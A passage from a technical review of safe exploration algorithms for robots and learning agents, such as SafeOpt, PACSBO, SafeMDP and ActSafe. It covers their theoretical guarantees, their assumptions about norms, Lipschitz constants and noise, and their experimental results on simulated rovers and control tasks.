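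They therefore also ran SafeOpt itself on one function, with the threshold slightly below the function's average value and a valid Lipschitz constant. Of 10,000 runs from random safe starting points, 2,862 included an unsafe trial. This was the worst of the 100 functions, and the average over all of them was 3.95 per cent. The average makes it less surprising that engineers have used β = 2 on real robots without accidents, but the worst case shows that such a record is weak evidence that the next robot will be safe.

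An engineer cannot tune β on the real system by starting at 2 and raising it if something goes wrong, because the tuning trials must themselves be safe. The clearest evidence that β is too small is a harmful trial, and a lack of accidents is only weak evidence that β is large enough. Even on the worst function, 71 per cent of runs had no unsafe trial, so an engineer who tested β = 2 in a single run would probably have approved it. Tuning on a simulator or a second machine avoids the harm, but it adds the assumption that the two systems are alike.

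This argument applies only where every failure is unacceptable. If a robot can fall over a few times without damage, Fiedler and colleagues recommend algorithms that tolerate some crashes, since these can try riskier settings and may find better ones.

### Computing β from a limit on the norm

One response is to use the theory unchanged. Fiedler and colleagues' Real-β-SafeOpt recomputes β in every round from the noise level, the upper limit B on the RKHS norm and the kernel values between the actions tried so far, without needing the maximum information gain. In earlier experiments with this kind of formula, the bounds were often not much wider than with the usual constants.

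The following table compares it with SafeOpt at β = 2 and with LoSBO, their algorithm that relies on a Lipschitz constant. Each algorithm ran 10,000 times on each of the 100 functions. Performance is the value of the best action found, scaled so that the threshold is 0 per cent and the function's maximum is 100 per cent.

| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
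|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (true norm) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

When B was set to the true norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, but in almost a third of them the bounds were too wide for the agent to begin exploring. When B was a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe, although the permitted failure probability was 1 per cent. Setting B to twice the true norm as a precaution kept every run safe, but in two thirds of them the agent could not begin exploring.

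Real-β-SafeOpt therefore replaces an unknown β with an unknown B. Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways, for example as a kind of energy that gives more weight to rapid oscillations, but Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these and found none that turns an engineer's knowledge of a machine into a value for B. Without such a method, a user can't tell whether a guess is cautious. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of algorithms that rely on a limit on this norm.

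### Relying on slope and noise instead

LoSBO leaves B out of the safety check, which uses only the Lipschitz constant L and the noise limit E. The Gaussian process only helps choose among the certified actions, so a wrong lengthscale may slow the search but will not make it harmful. Engineers can also tune β freely, even during a run. In the comparison, LoSBO used β = 2, which is too optimistic for functions with a norm of 10. This setting may explain why LoSBO found better actions than Real-β-SafeOpt, and it did not affect safety.

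Fiedler and colleagues did not test what happens when L or E is wrong. They calculated L from each function's steepest slope and added 10 per cent, which nobody can do with an unknown machine. The noise limit, E, was also correct by construction. Real noise may have no limit. If it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the designer sets E = 0.4, about one reading in 30,000 is too high by more than E, and the guarantee is no longer certain.

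A larger E can be useful even when the noise limit is correct. An action just above the threshold is safe, but noise can push its reading below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the noise limit in their experiments to avoid such false alarms. They have not proved that LoSBO eventually explores everything it could reach, and they suspect it doesn't in some unusual cases.

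LoSBO replaces B with L and E. An engineer may be able to derive L from physics or from a detailed simulation. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L and E are unknown too, and that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm. They are right that finding L takes work, and estimating it on the real system would again take trials that must be safe. But L has physical units, so somebody who knows the machine can judge whether its temperature could rise by more than two degrees per dial position, even if they have no way to judge whether a norm of 10 is plausible.

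### Estimating the norm from data

Another group of researchers keeps the norm but estimates it during exploration. A Gaussian process's prediction has a norm of its own, which a computer can calculate, but it tends to approach the true norm from below as data accumulate. Using it directly would make the agent too optimistic. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, correct for this in two steps. First, a neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms makes a guess. The program then generates q random functions that pass through the agent's readings, up to noise, and checks whether the guess satisfies

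B ≥ average norm + (largest norm − smallest norm)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2q)).

The norms are those of the random functions, and the second term accounts for the program having generated only q of them. If B is still too small after the program generates more functions, the program multiplies B by a safety factor. In examples with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable B fell from 5.71 after five readings to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the agent is cautious at first and becomes less cautious as it takes more readings.

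The formula bounds the true norm only if the random functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues describe how this can fail when the true norm is very large, there are few readings, and the random functions are too smooth. In one simulation, they deliberately made the random functions too smooth. PACSBO stayed safe, while SafeOpt, given a norm limit of 0.4 when the true norm was 2, made an unsafe trial. They left a proof of safety to later work.

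The 2025 paper supplies such a guarantee. Its algorithm now sorts 1,000 random functions by norm, discards fewer than 80 of those with the largest norms, and sets B no lower than the largest remaining norm, instead of using the average. With the settings in the experiments, the probability that all trials are safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. That may be enough for a laboratory pendulum but not for a patient. Under a stricter guarantee, the algorithm could discard fewer functions, so B would rise and the agent would explore less.

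In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimated norm was too low only twice. The algorithm stayed safe while it adjusted controllers in six simulated robot and control tasks. SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often violated the limit and, in one task, crashed a lunar lander. On a real pendulum, the algorithm improved the controller in 30 trials without a failure.

The proof requires the norm of the true function to be drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on f, because a real machine has one fixed function and nobody knows what distribution it came from. Their 200 test functions were weighted sums of kernels with random centres, much like the random functions used for the estimate, so the test does not show how well the assumption fits real machines.

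All the readings also come from the safe side of the threshold, yet Tokmak and colleagues expect the function to change most sharply in unsafe regions. For example, if a system multiplies its error by 0.9999 at each step, the error shrinks towards zero, but if it multiplies it by 1.0001, the error keeps growing. They use this expectation to justify estimating separate norms for small regions around the trials, which lets the agent explore faster where f is smooth. But two functions that agree on every tried action can differ in how steeply they fall just beyond those actions, and only the choice of random functions determines whether B allows for the steeper one. The method replaces a guess about the norm with a guess about which functions are typical, and it still needs the right kernel.

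### When nothing tried is similar

None of these corrections helps an agent that has no data near its current situation. When a self-driving car first encounters a flooded road, every action may have a lower bound far below the threshold, including stopping in the middle of the road. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask its human mentor what to do in such situations.

In each of T rounds, their agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action m(x) and takes it. The payoff μ(x,a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent's regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus its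 own.

The regularity assumption, called local generalisation, is that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

If the agent follows advice in situation x that the mentor gave for x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L times the distance between x and x′. This assumption concerns how well advice carries over. The agent does not have to estimate the value of any action or know L, although L affects how large the regret can be.

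This is not enough by itself. Suppose situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk that averages 1 in 40,000 when L = 1. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so advice about one section doesn't help in another. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Its probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is never in danger. Plaut and colleagues use a worst case of this kind to prove that rare questions are not enough in general.

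The example works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. A driver who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance has a much simpler policy, and a few answers narrow down that distance. If the agent knows a simple class of policies that contains the mentor's, and situations do not concentrate too heavily on the hardest cases, the following algorithm works. The agent gives every candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, which keeps mistakes rare. In most rounds it picks a policy at random according to these weights and follows it. It asks the mentor in a small random share of rounds. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks whenever the mentor has not recommended the proposed action in any sufficiently similar situation.

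The main theorem covers two actions, and an extension covers more. If n numbers describe a situation, then over T rounds the expected regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the total regret and the share of rounds with questions tend to zero, but very slowly when n is large. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of rounds with questions is 10 per cent for n = 1 and 72 per cent for n = 10. The regret factor is 0.01 for n = 1 but 0.52 for n = 10, which guarantees little when the quantity at stake is a probability.

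In that model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) adds rewards and lets actions determine later states, some of which the agent can never leave, and nobody resets it. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. Some earlier work compares the agent and mentor only on the states the agent reaches, so an agent that ruins its prospects in the first step counts as successful if it acts as well as it can from there.

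Under local generalisation and the usual learning assumptions, the agent's average loss per step and its rate of asking both tend to zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only finitely many states, where an agent can eventually ask about each one. The last step of the proof shows, surprisingly, that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns high reward in this setting, without modification. This need not be true in a particular environment, since a robot that never moves may be perfectly safe and achieve nothing.

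The average loss again shrinks slowly, roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The agent also inherits the mentor's mistakes, because the theorems only compare the agent with the mentor. The mentor must also be available to answer in time. Local generalisation can fail too. If a car's sensors don't detect ice, an icy road is at distance zero from a dry one, and the car will follow the mentor's advice for the dry road without asking again.

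## Actions that change what can be done next

In a bandit problem, the agent can choose any action it has certified as safe, whatever it did before. A rover can choose only among the moves available from its current position, and each move changes that position. A state can therefore meet the safety threshold even though every move out of it leads to a state below the threshold. An agent that checks only the next state may enter a state like this, where it must either stay permanently or move to an unsafe state.

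### A map with a trap

Suppose a rover moves between five places, A to E, along fixed one-way routes and can also stay where it is. B and C lie on the opposite side of A from D and E. Each place has a safety value, which the rover reads exactly. The safety threshold is h = 5, the Lipschitz constant is L = 1 per metre, and the seed set contains only A.

| Place | Exits | True value | Distance from A | Value guaranteed by the reading at A |
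|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | C | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| C | A | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| D | E | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| E | A | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The rover may enter a place only if it meets three conditions:

- Safety: the guaranteed value is at least 5. This holds for B, C and D.
- Reachability: a single move leads there from the current safe set. From A, the rover can reach B and D.
- Returnability: a path of certified places leads from there back to the safe set. C leads straight to A, and B leads to A through C. D leads only to E, which is not certified.

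Only B meets all three, so the safe set grows from {A} to {A, B}. In the next round the rover can reach C from B, and the set becomes {A, B, C}. D never joins the set, although its value is 7. The rover would stay out of D even if E were safe with a true value of 6, because the value at A guarantees only 3 at E, and B and C are further from E.

The rover enters B relying on a certificate for C, which it has not visited. Uncertainty about one place can therefore keep it out of several others. If noise reduced the lower bound at A from 9 to 7.5, the guaranteed value would still be 5.5 at B but only 4.5 at C. The rover would then have no certified way back from B, so it could not leave A.

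### SafeMDP

In 2016, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* extended SafeOpt to this setting with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent knows the state next(s,a) to which each action leads, and the same action in the same state always leads to the same place. It does not know the safety function g. For a set S of states whose values the agent knows to within ε, the three conditions become operators on sets:

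safe(S) = S and every state s with g(s′) − ε − L·d(s,s′) ≥ h for some s′ in S

reach(S) = S and every state next(s′,a) with s′ in S

return(X,S) = S and every state in X from which some action leads into S

The last operator covers return paths of one step. Applying it again to its own result adds states two steps away, and repeating this until nothing changes gives return*(X,S), which covers paths of any length inside X. The agent may then expand its safe set to

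safe(S) ∩ reach(S) ∩ return*(safe(S), S).

Repeating the whole expansion from the seed set gives the largest set that any method could certify with accuracy ε. On the map with ε = 0, that set is {A, B, C}.

Since the agent does not know g, SafeMDP replaces g(s′) − ε with a lower confidence bound from a Gaussian process. Each round then has four steps:

1. Update the confidence bounds and use the three conditions to enlarge the safe set.
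2. Find the expanders in the safe set, as SafeOpt does.
3. Choose the expander with the widest confidence interval as the next target.
4. Travel there by the shortest safe path and take a reading.

The agent stops when no expanders remain or all their intervals are narrower than ε. The third step does not account for distance, so the rover may cross the whole map for one reading and then cross it again for the next. SafeMDP also does not use reward, since it is designed only to find out where the agent can safely go.

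Its theorem needs the same limits on g and the noise as SafeOpt's, and any two seed states must be connected by a path inside the seed set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits, including those on the way to a target, is then above the threshold. Safe exploration is also complete, meaning that after a finite number of readings the safe set contains every state the agent could certify with accuracy ε, and that it never contains a state that exact knowledge would exclude. The limit on the number of readings has the same form as SafeOpt's and is just as far from practical use.

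Sometimes safety depends on the action as well as the state. A rover may be able to drive down a slope that it cannot climb. SafeMDP handles this by adding an action-state for every state-action pair. When the agent takes action a in state s, it first enters the action-state, whose only exit leads to next(s,a). The action-state has the same safety value as the action. The algorithm needs no other change, and the returnability condition also covers where the action leads. The added states make the problem larger, since a grid of 8,400 cells with four moves per cell gains up to 33,600 action-states.

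### The 2016 rover experiment

The experiment used a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into cells of one square metre. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold allowed only 25. A move's safety value was the height of the current cell minus that of the next, so the threshold allowed a climb of 0.4 metres in one move but not 0.5, and it allowed every descent. The area contained a crater that the rover could enter by safe moves but could not leave, so the threshold alone could not keep it from getting trapped.

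SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations, without attempting an unsafe move or entering the crater. A version without returnability soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version without the safety threshold crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover that moved at random. Another version kept all the safety conditions but ignored expanders. It was safe but explored only a small part of the area. This result supports the use of expanders more strongly than SafeOpt's first tests on real data did.

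The theorem does not cover this experiment, which fixed β at 2, used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders, and relied on kernel parameters tuned for both safety and good exploration on this grid. A rover on unfamiliar ground would need another way to set those parameters. The comparison also covers only one piece of terrain.

### Requiring a probable return

Moldovan and Abbeel had simulated a Mars rover four years earlier, under their requirement that it be able to return home with probability at least δ. They allow moves with uncertain outcomes and argue that safety is then a property of policies, not of states or actions. Suppose a crossing traps the rover 5 per cent of the time and δ is 0.9. A policy that crosses twice has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the trap and is acceptable, while one that crosses three times has an 86 per cent chance and is not, a difference that a list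 of permitted actions cannot express.

Replacing uncertain moves with their averages does not work either. Suppose the way home is either always open or always blocked, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home, when its real chance is 50 per cent.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets the exact requirement is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. They therefore impose a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. It uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step. If the way home is open with probability 0.8, the penalty per attempt is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Under the average model, the expected number of attempts is 1.25, so the total penalty is 0.4, twice the true probability of being stuck. The stricter condition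 keeps the agent safe but also rules out some policies that meet the exact requirement.

With this condition, the agent first finds the best policy for returning, then the best exploration policy that keeps the chance of returning high enough. Moldovan and Abbeel solved both problems by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The agent has to plan again after each step because every observation changes what it believes about the terrain.

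Their test covered two square kilometres of Mars, divided into squares of 20 by 20 metres, and each run lasted 15,000 steps. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain's heights, expressed as entropy.

| Required probability of return | Planning time per step | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5.86 s | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 10.94 s | 12,660 |
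| 0.70 | 4.57 s | 35,975 |
| None | 1.62 s | 3,214 |

Planning for the whole run would take about 24 hours at 5.86 seconds per step. The unconstrained rover planned fastest but learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Standard exploration methods assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Where this is false, a safety requirement can improve exploration as well as prevent harm.

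SafeMDP avoids linear programming because it handles the threshold and the routes separately. It needs only set operations and a shortest-path search, and it could use one-metre cells instead of 20-metre ones. The trade-off is that, unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's method, it does not allow random or uncertain moves.

### Stopping when the safe set is large enough

Mapping the entire safe region wastes effort if the agent's task is to earn reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) introduces SNO-MDP, an algorithm that first enlarges the safe set as SafeMDP does and then looks for reward inside it.

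To decide when to switch, the agent keeps a second, optimistic set like GoOSE's, containing every state that could still turn out to be safe, reachable and returnable. It then plans as if every state in this set were safe, with the lowest plausible rewards inside the safe set and the highest plausible rewards outside. These assumptions favour leaving the safe set, so if the best plan still stays inside, more exploration cannot increase reward and the agent stops. For instance, it stops if every state inside gives a reward of at least 5 per step and none outside can give more than 4. Stopping early affects only reward, because the agent stays in its safe set in both phases.

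Wachi and Sui tested this on a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain with randomly generated rewards. The agent earned 78 per cent of a fully informed agent's reward with early stopping and 49 per cent without it. SafeMDP, which does not look for reward, earned 34 per cent. A version that weighted each uncertain state by its probability of being safe earned 81 per cent, but its reward has not been proven near-optimal. No method took an unsafe action.

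### CoLSafe-MDP

In September 2026, Murali and colleagues published CoLSafe-MDP, which keeps the two phases but replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. The agent again maintains a pessimistic safe set, where it may go, and an optimistic one. In the first phase, it looks for states in the pessimistic set from which one move leads to a state only in the optimistic set. It travels to the one with the widest confidence interval and takes readings on the way. The phase ends when every interval in the pessimistic set is narrower than 2m, for a margin m that the designer chooses. In the second phase, the agent follows the policy with the highest plausible reward inside the pessimistic set.

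With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits is safe. The first phase lasts at most D·|S|·N steps, where D is the largest number of steps the shortest route between any two permitted states can take, |S| is the number of states, and N is the number of nearby readings needed to bring the error below m. For a 20 by 20 grid with D = 38 and N = 10, the limit is 152,000 steps. Murali and colleagues expect far fewer in practice, since each reading also gives information about neighbouring cells.

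The final policy's total discounted reward is within 2m/(1 − γ) of the optimum. With the margin m of about 0.14 from ten readings, the policy could lose up to the equivalent of 0.28 per step. More readings cannot reduce this below 0.16, twice the estimator's permanent bias. The paper also has no counterpart to SafeMDP's proof of completeness, so the optimum in this guarantee is best understood as the best policy within the set the agent has certified, which may be small.

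On a synthetic 20 by 20 grid, CoLSafe-MDP and SNO-MDP with early stopping reached similar rewards, and neither took an unsafe action. CoLSafe-MDP's computing time hardly grew between 50 and 300 iterations, while that of SNO-MDP rose steeply. The second test used a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain in which slopes above 29 degrees were unsafe:

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
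| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Unsafe states entered | 0 | 1 |
| Time for the second phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

Murali and colleagues conclude that their algorithm finds nearly three times as many safe states without a violation. The reported count cannot be right, because a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells and they describe a sixth of them as unsafe, which leaves about 1,330. If the comparison figure of 674 is correct, the true ratio is at most about 2. They do not explain the discrepancy.

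Even a correct count would be a doubtful measure, because early stopping is designed to leave safe states uncertified when they do not seem worth visiting. The difference in reward is more informative, but it depends on how well each algorithm was set up. Murali and colleagues had to change SNO-MDP's parameters to reproduce its earlier results, and they used the same parameters on Mars as on the synthetic grid. Wachi and Sui had fitted a kernel to the heights of their terrain, and their agent took no unsafe action. The single violation is therefore weak evidence about Gaussian processes in general. The evidence for faster computation is much stronger, because the speedup agrees with the theory and appears in both tests.

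### What the agent must know in advance

SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP require known transitions, a finite number of states, a known Lipschitz constant and a seed set. If the rover on the five-place map sets off from A towards B but slips and ends up at D, it is trapped, even though every certificate was correct. Loose sand could cause such a slip on a real planet.

A finite state space works better for a map than for a moving machine. If a machine's position, speed, tilt and rate of turn each have 100 levels, there are 100 million states, and CoLSafe-MDP would have to store its running sums for each one.

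The Lipschitz constant matters most on rough ground. Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08 per cell on Mars, the same value as on the synthetic grid, so if one cell has a slope of 20 degrees, its neighbour can have at most 24. The slope at a crater rim could easily change faster than that, and the safety proof would then not apply. A larger L would be safer but would slow the rover. Even with L = 0.08, a cell can certify its neighbour only if its estimated slope is below about 21.5 degrees, well under the limit of 29.

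*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) does not require known transitions, but each action must still have a fixed outcome. The agent takes an action only if it can return to the seed set from every outcome consistent with the data. To limit those outcomes, the designer must supply Lipschitz constants for the transitions themselves.

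## Predicting consequences with a learned model of the environment

If the transitions are unknown, the agent must learn the dynamics, the function f in

next state = f(s,a) + noise.

An agent that has learned an approximation of f can test a policy in this model before trying it in the world. Data on one action also improve the model's predictions about other actions and about sequences of actions.

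Suppose a toy car is driving towards a wall at 4 metres per step. Braking with force a, a number between 0 and 1, lowers the speed by k·a, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. The agent has only ever braked gently, and its data show that k lies between 0.8 and 1.2. It has never made an emergency stop with a = 1, but it can calculate one for each possible k:

| k | Speed after each step | Stopping distance |
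|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.8, 1.6, 0.4, 0 | 4.8 m |
| 1.0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 m |
| 0.8 | 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8, 0 | 8 m |

If the car starts to brake 7 metres from the wall, it will stop with a metre to spare at the middle estimate of k, but it will crash if k = 0.8. The agent must therefore start braking at 8 metres. Further gentle braking, on any route and for any purpose, might narrow the estimate of k to between 0.95 and 1.05, and then 6.5 metres would be enough.

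This assumes that the effect of braking is proportional to its force, which is false if the wheels lock at full force.

### Planning against the worst plausible model

In general, f is a function and not a single number k. A Gaussian process gives a prediction μ(s,a) and a standard deviation σ(s,a) for each number that describes the next state. The set of plausible models contains every function f̃ with

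|f̃(s,a) − μ(s,a)| ≤ β·σ(s,a)

for all states and actions, and for every one of those numbers. After each episode the agent recomputes these limits and discards the functions outside them. If the noise is Gaussian and the RKHS norm of f is below a known limit, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true f never leaves the set.

Let J(π,f̃) be the expected total cost of policy π if the dynamics were f̃. The agent may use π when

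max J(π,f̃) ≤ d,

where the maximum is over all plausible models and d is the cost budget. The true model is one of them, so the true expected cost is within budget too. The expectation covers the randomness of the environment, and the maximum covers epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove.

No computer can find the worst model exactly, because that would require searching through infinitely many functions and simulating whole episodes in each. Methods of this kind therefore differ mainly in what they use instead of an exact search.

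An early method, by Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause (2017), used a Lyapunov function instead of simulating episodes. A Lyapunov function is a quantity like energy that falls from each step to the next when a system is stable. If it falls for every plausible next state in a region, the system cannot leave the region. The agent collected data there, updated its Gaussian process and enlarged the region. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) argues that this method assumes access to a simulator and so does not suit ordinary online learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adds that the 2017 method needed manual resets at every time step and a grid over the state space.

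### How the model and the permitted region limit each other

The agent can collect data only where it is allowed to go, which in turn depends on the data it has already collected. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask how far an agent can explore in this way if every state it visits must satisfy a constraint. Their environment is deterministic. For each state and action, the uncertain model gives a set of possible next states that must include the true one.

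A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every possible next state forms a pair in the zone with at least one action. An agent that stays in the zone therefore always has a safe action available. A more accurate model permits a larger zone because it narrows the set of possible next states, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

Suppose a robot stands on a table whose edge is at position 10. It can stay where it is or push itself forward, and it initially knows only that a push moves it between 1 and 3 units. The furthest position from which it may push is 7, since even the longest push from there ends at 10. It tries this and moves 1.5 units. Suppose the length of a push can change by at most 0.2 units per unit of position. A push from position 8.25 then moves the robot at most 1.75 units, so this position is now permitted.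 If the next push also moves it 1.5 units, the limit rises to 8.46. If every push moves it 1.5 units, the limit approaches 8.5, the last position from which a push ends on the table, and is within 0.01 of it after three trials.

At 8.5, neither the model nor the zone can improve the other. Yang and colleagues call such a point an equilibrium and describe it as the goal of safe exploration. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between finding the largest feasible zone for the current model and removing every transition that the data and the Lipschitz limit rule out. They prove that the zone never shrinks, that the model's uncertainty never grows, and that both converge.

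They also prove that this process needs a regularity assumption, because a zone that is already the largest for its model can grow only if data collected inside it improve the model's predictions outside it.

Removing every impossible transition is equivalent to the clique decision problem, which is NP-hard. The practical algorithm therefore removes only the transitions that a simpler test rules out, which may leave more uncertainty in the model than necessary. Yang and colleagues report that it reached the equilibrium within a few iterations in classic control tasks, without violating a constraint. These tasks are small and have no random noise, and the agent can start an episode in any state it chooses.

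### ActSafe: exploring before optimising

ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, works with noisy dynamics and a cost budget for each episode. It extends SafeOpt's idea of a safe set from single actions to whole policies. Its proof assumes Gaussian noise, a limit on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the cost, and a seed set of policies that meet the budget. A new policy π joins the safe set if a policy π′ already in it satisfies

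(worst plausible cost of π′) + D(π,π′) ≤ d.

The distance D limits how much the expected cost can change when the agent replaces π′ with π. It adds up two effects over the T steps of an episode. The different action may itself have a higher cost, and it may lead to a different state, from which every remaining step could have a higher cost.

The second effect makes D very large. For example, an episode might have 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step, Lipschitz constants of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If π′ leaves 10 units of the budget unused, the actions of π may differ from those of π′ by only about 0.0001 at each step. As and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is hard to evaluate for continuous states and actions. Their practical version drops D and checks directly whether the worst plausible cost of π is within budget.

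ActSafe has two phases. During the first n* episodes, it ignores the task's reward and follows the safe policy whose trajectory would pass through the states and actions with the largest total standard deviation. The new data reduce the model's uncertainty, which lowers the worst plausible cost of many policies and adds some of them to the safe set. In the second phase, the agent maximises reward within that set.

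The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within budget in every episode. After the exploration phase, the agent can also find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best reachable reward. The required number of exploration episodes contains the factor T⁶/ε², so doubling the length of an episode multiplies the number required by at least 64. This bound, like SafeOpt's limit on the number of trials, is far too large for practical use.

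As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole. On the pendulum, the cost was the amount by which the speed of rotation exceeded 6, and the budget was zero. After ten episodes of exploration, the agent had to swing the pendulum up using only what it had learned. ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring. A version that planned with the average model and OPAX, an algorithm that seeks uncertain states without regard to safety, both incurred costs but earned more reward than ActSafe at the end.

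A second set of experiments used camera images in Safety Gym, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25. An ensemble of neural networks replaced the Gaussian process. ActSafe exceeded the budget far less than three other constrained methods, and it earned slightly less reward than the best of them, LAMBDA. However, each run began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. The warm-up made up 4 per cent of the 5 million training steps, and its 200 episodes would be enough to destroy many robots. As and colleagues compare it to data collection in a controlled setting. They also tried replacing it with 300,000 steps in a simulator whose motor strength and floor friction differed from those of the final environment. The transfer was consistently safe only when the agent both planned pessimistically and used an optimiser designed to stay inside the budget.

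In three tasks where the agent received reward only near the goal, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued reward from the start, and ActSafe broke the budget once. In a similar task with the cart and pole, one million exploration steps were enough for ActSafe, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that the safety limit kept ActSafe in a smaller region, so it reached the states with reward sooner. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover benefited similarly from its safety requirement, which kept it out of craters.

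### SOOPER: acting freely until the budget is at risk

An agent can also use a safety filter, or shield, which checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces it if it looks unsafe. Engineers can add a filter to any learning algorithm, but As and colleagues point out that it can make exploration arbitrarily bad. A policy that keeps proposing actions which the filter replaces may learn little from them. Many filters also rely on hand-designed constraints, and Yang and colleagues observe that these are usually too restrictive.

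Wendl and colleagues address both problems with an algorithm called SOOPER. Its filter uses the learned model, and the agent's policy learns to anticipate the filter. The agent starts with a fallback policy that is cautious but not very good, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data. At each step it asks what would happen if it took the proposed action now and followed the fallback policy from then on. It proceeds if

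accumulated cost + discount × predicted future cost < d.

The agent follows the fallback policy if its accumulated cost plus its discounted predicted future cost exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 10, the accumulated cost is 6 and the discount has so far fallen to 0.8. The total then reaches the budget at a predicted future cost of 5. If the prediction is 4, the total is 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2 and the agent proceeds. If it is 6, the total is 10.8 and the agent falls back.

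The agent predicts costs pessimistically by simulating the average model and adding a penalty to the cost of each step, equal to a weight times the model's standard deviation there. Wendl and colleagues prove that a large enough weight makes the simulated cost an upper bound on the worst plausible cost, so the agent doesn't have to search for the worst plausible model. For a state described by four numbers, with a discount factor of 0.99, β = 3, a largest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, their formula gives a weight of 8,910. A standard deviation of only 0.01 would then add 89 to the cost of every step. In practice, the weight is tuned. In a simulated cart-and-pole task, larger weights kept the agent within budget more reliably without much loss of reward.

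The proof assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the RKHS norm, which are the same kind of assumptions as in ActSafe's proof. It also requires a fallback policy that meets the budget under every model that is plausible before learning starts. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the expected cost is within budget in every episode.

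The check as written seems to allow an expected cost above the budget when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 10, discounting is negligible and the model is exact. An action has an even chance of leading to an unavoidable cost of 18, and otherwise costs nothing. Its expected cost is 9, so the agent may take it. If no cost follows, the agent's accumulated cost is still 0, and it may take the same action again. The expected total cost from the start of the episode is then 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 13.5. This can happen because, for past actions, the check counts only the costs incurred and not the risks taken. An agent that subtracted 9 from its budget each time it took the action, whatever the outcome, would not take it a second time. The problem cannot arise when each action has a fixed outcome.

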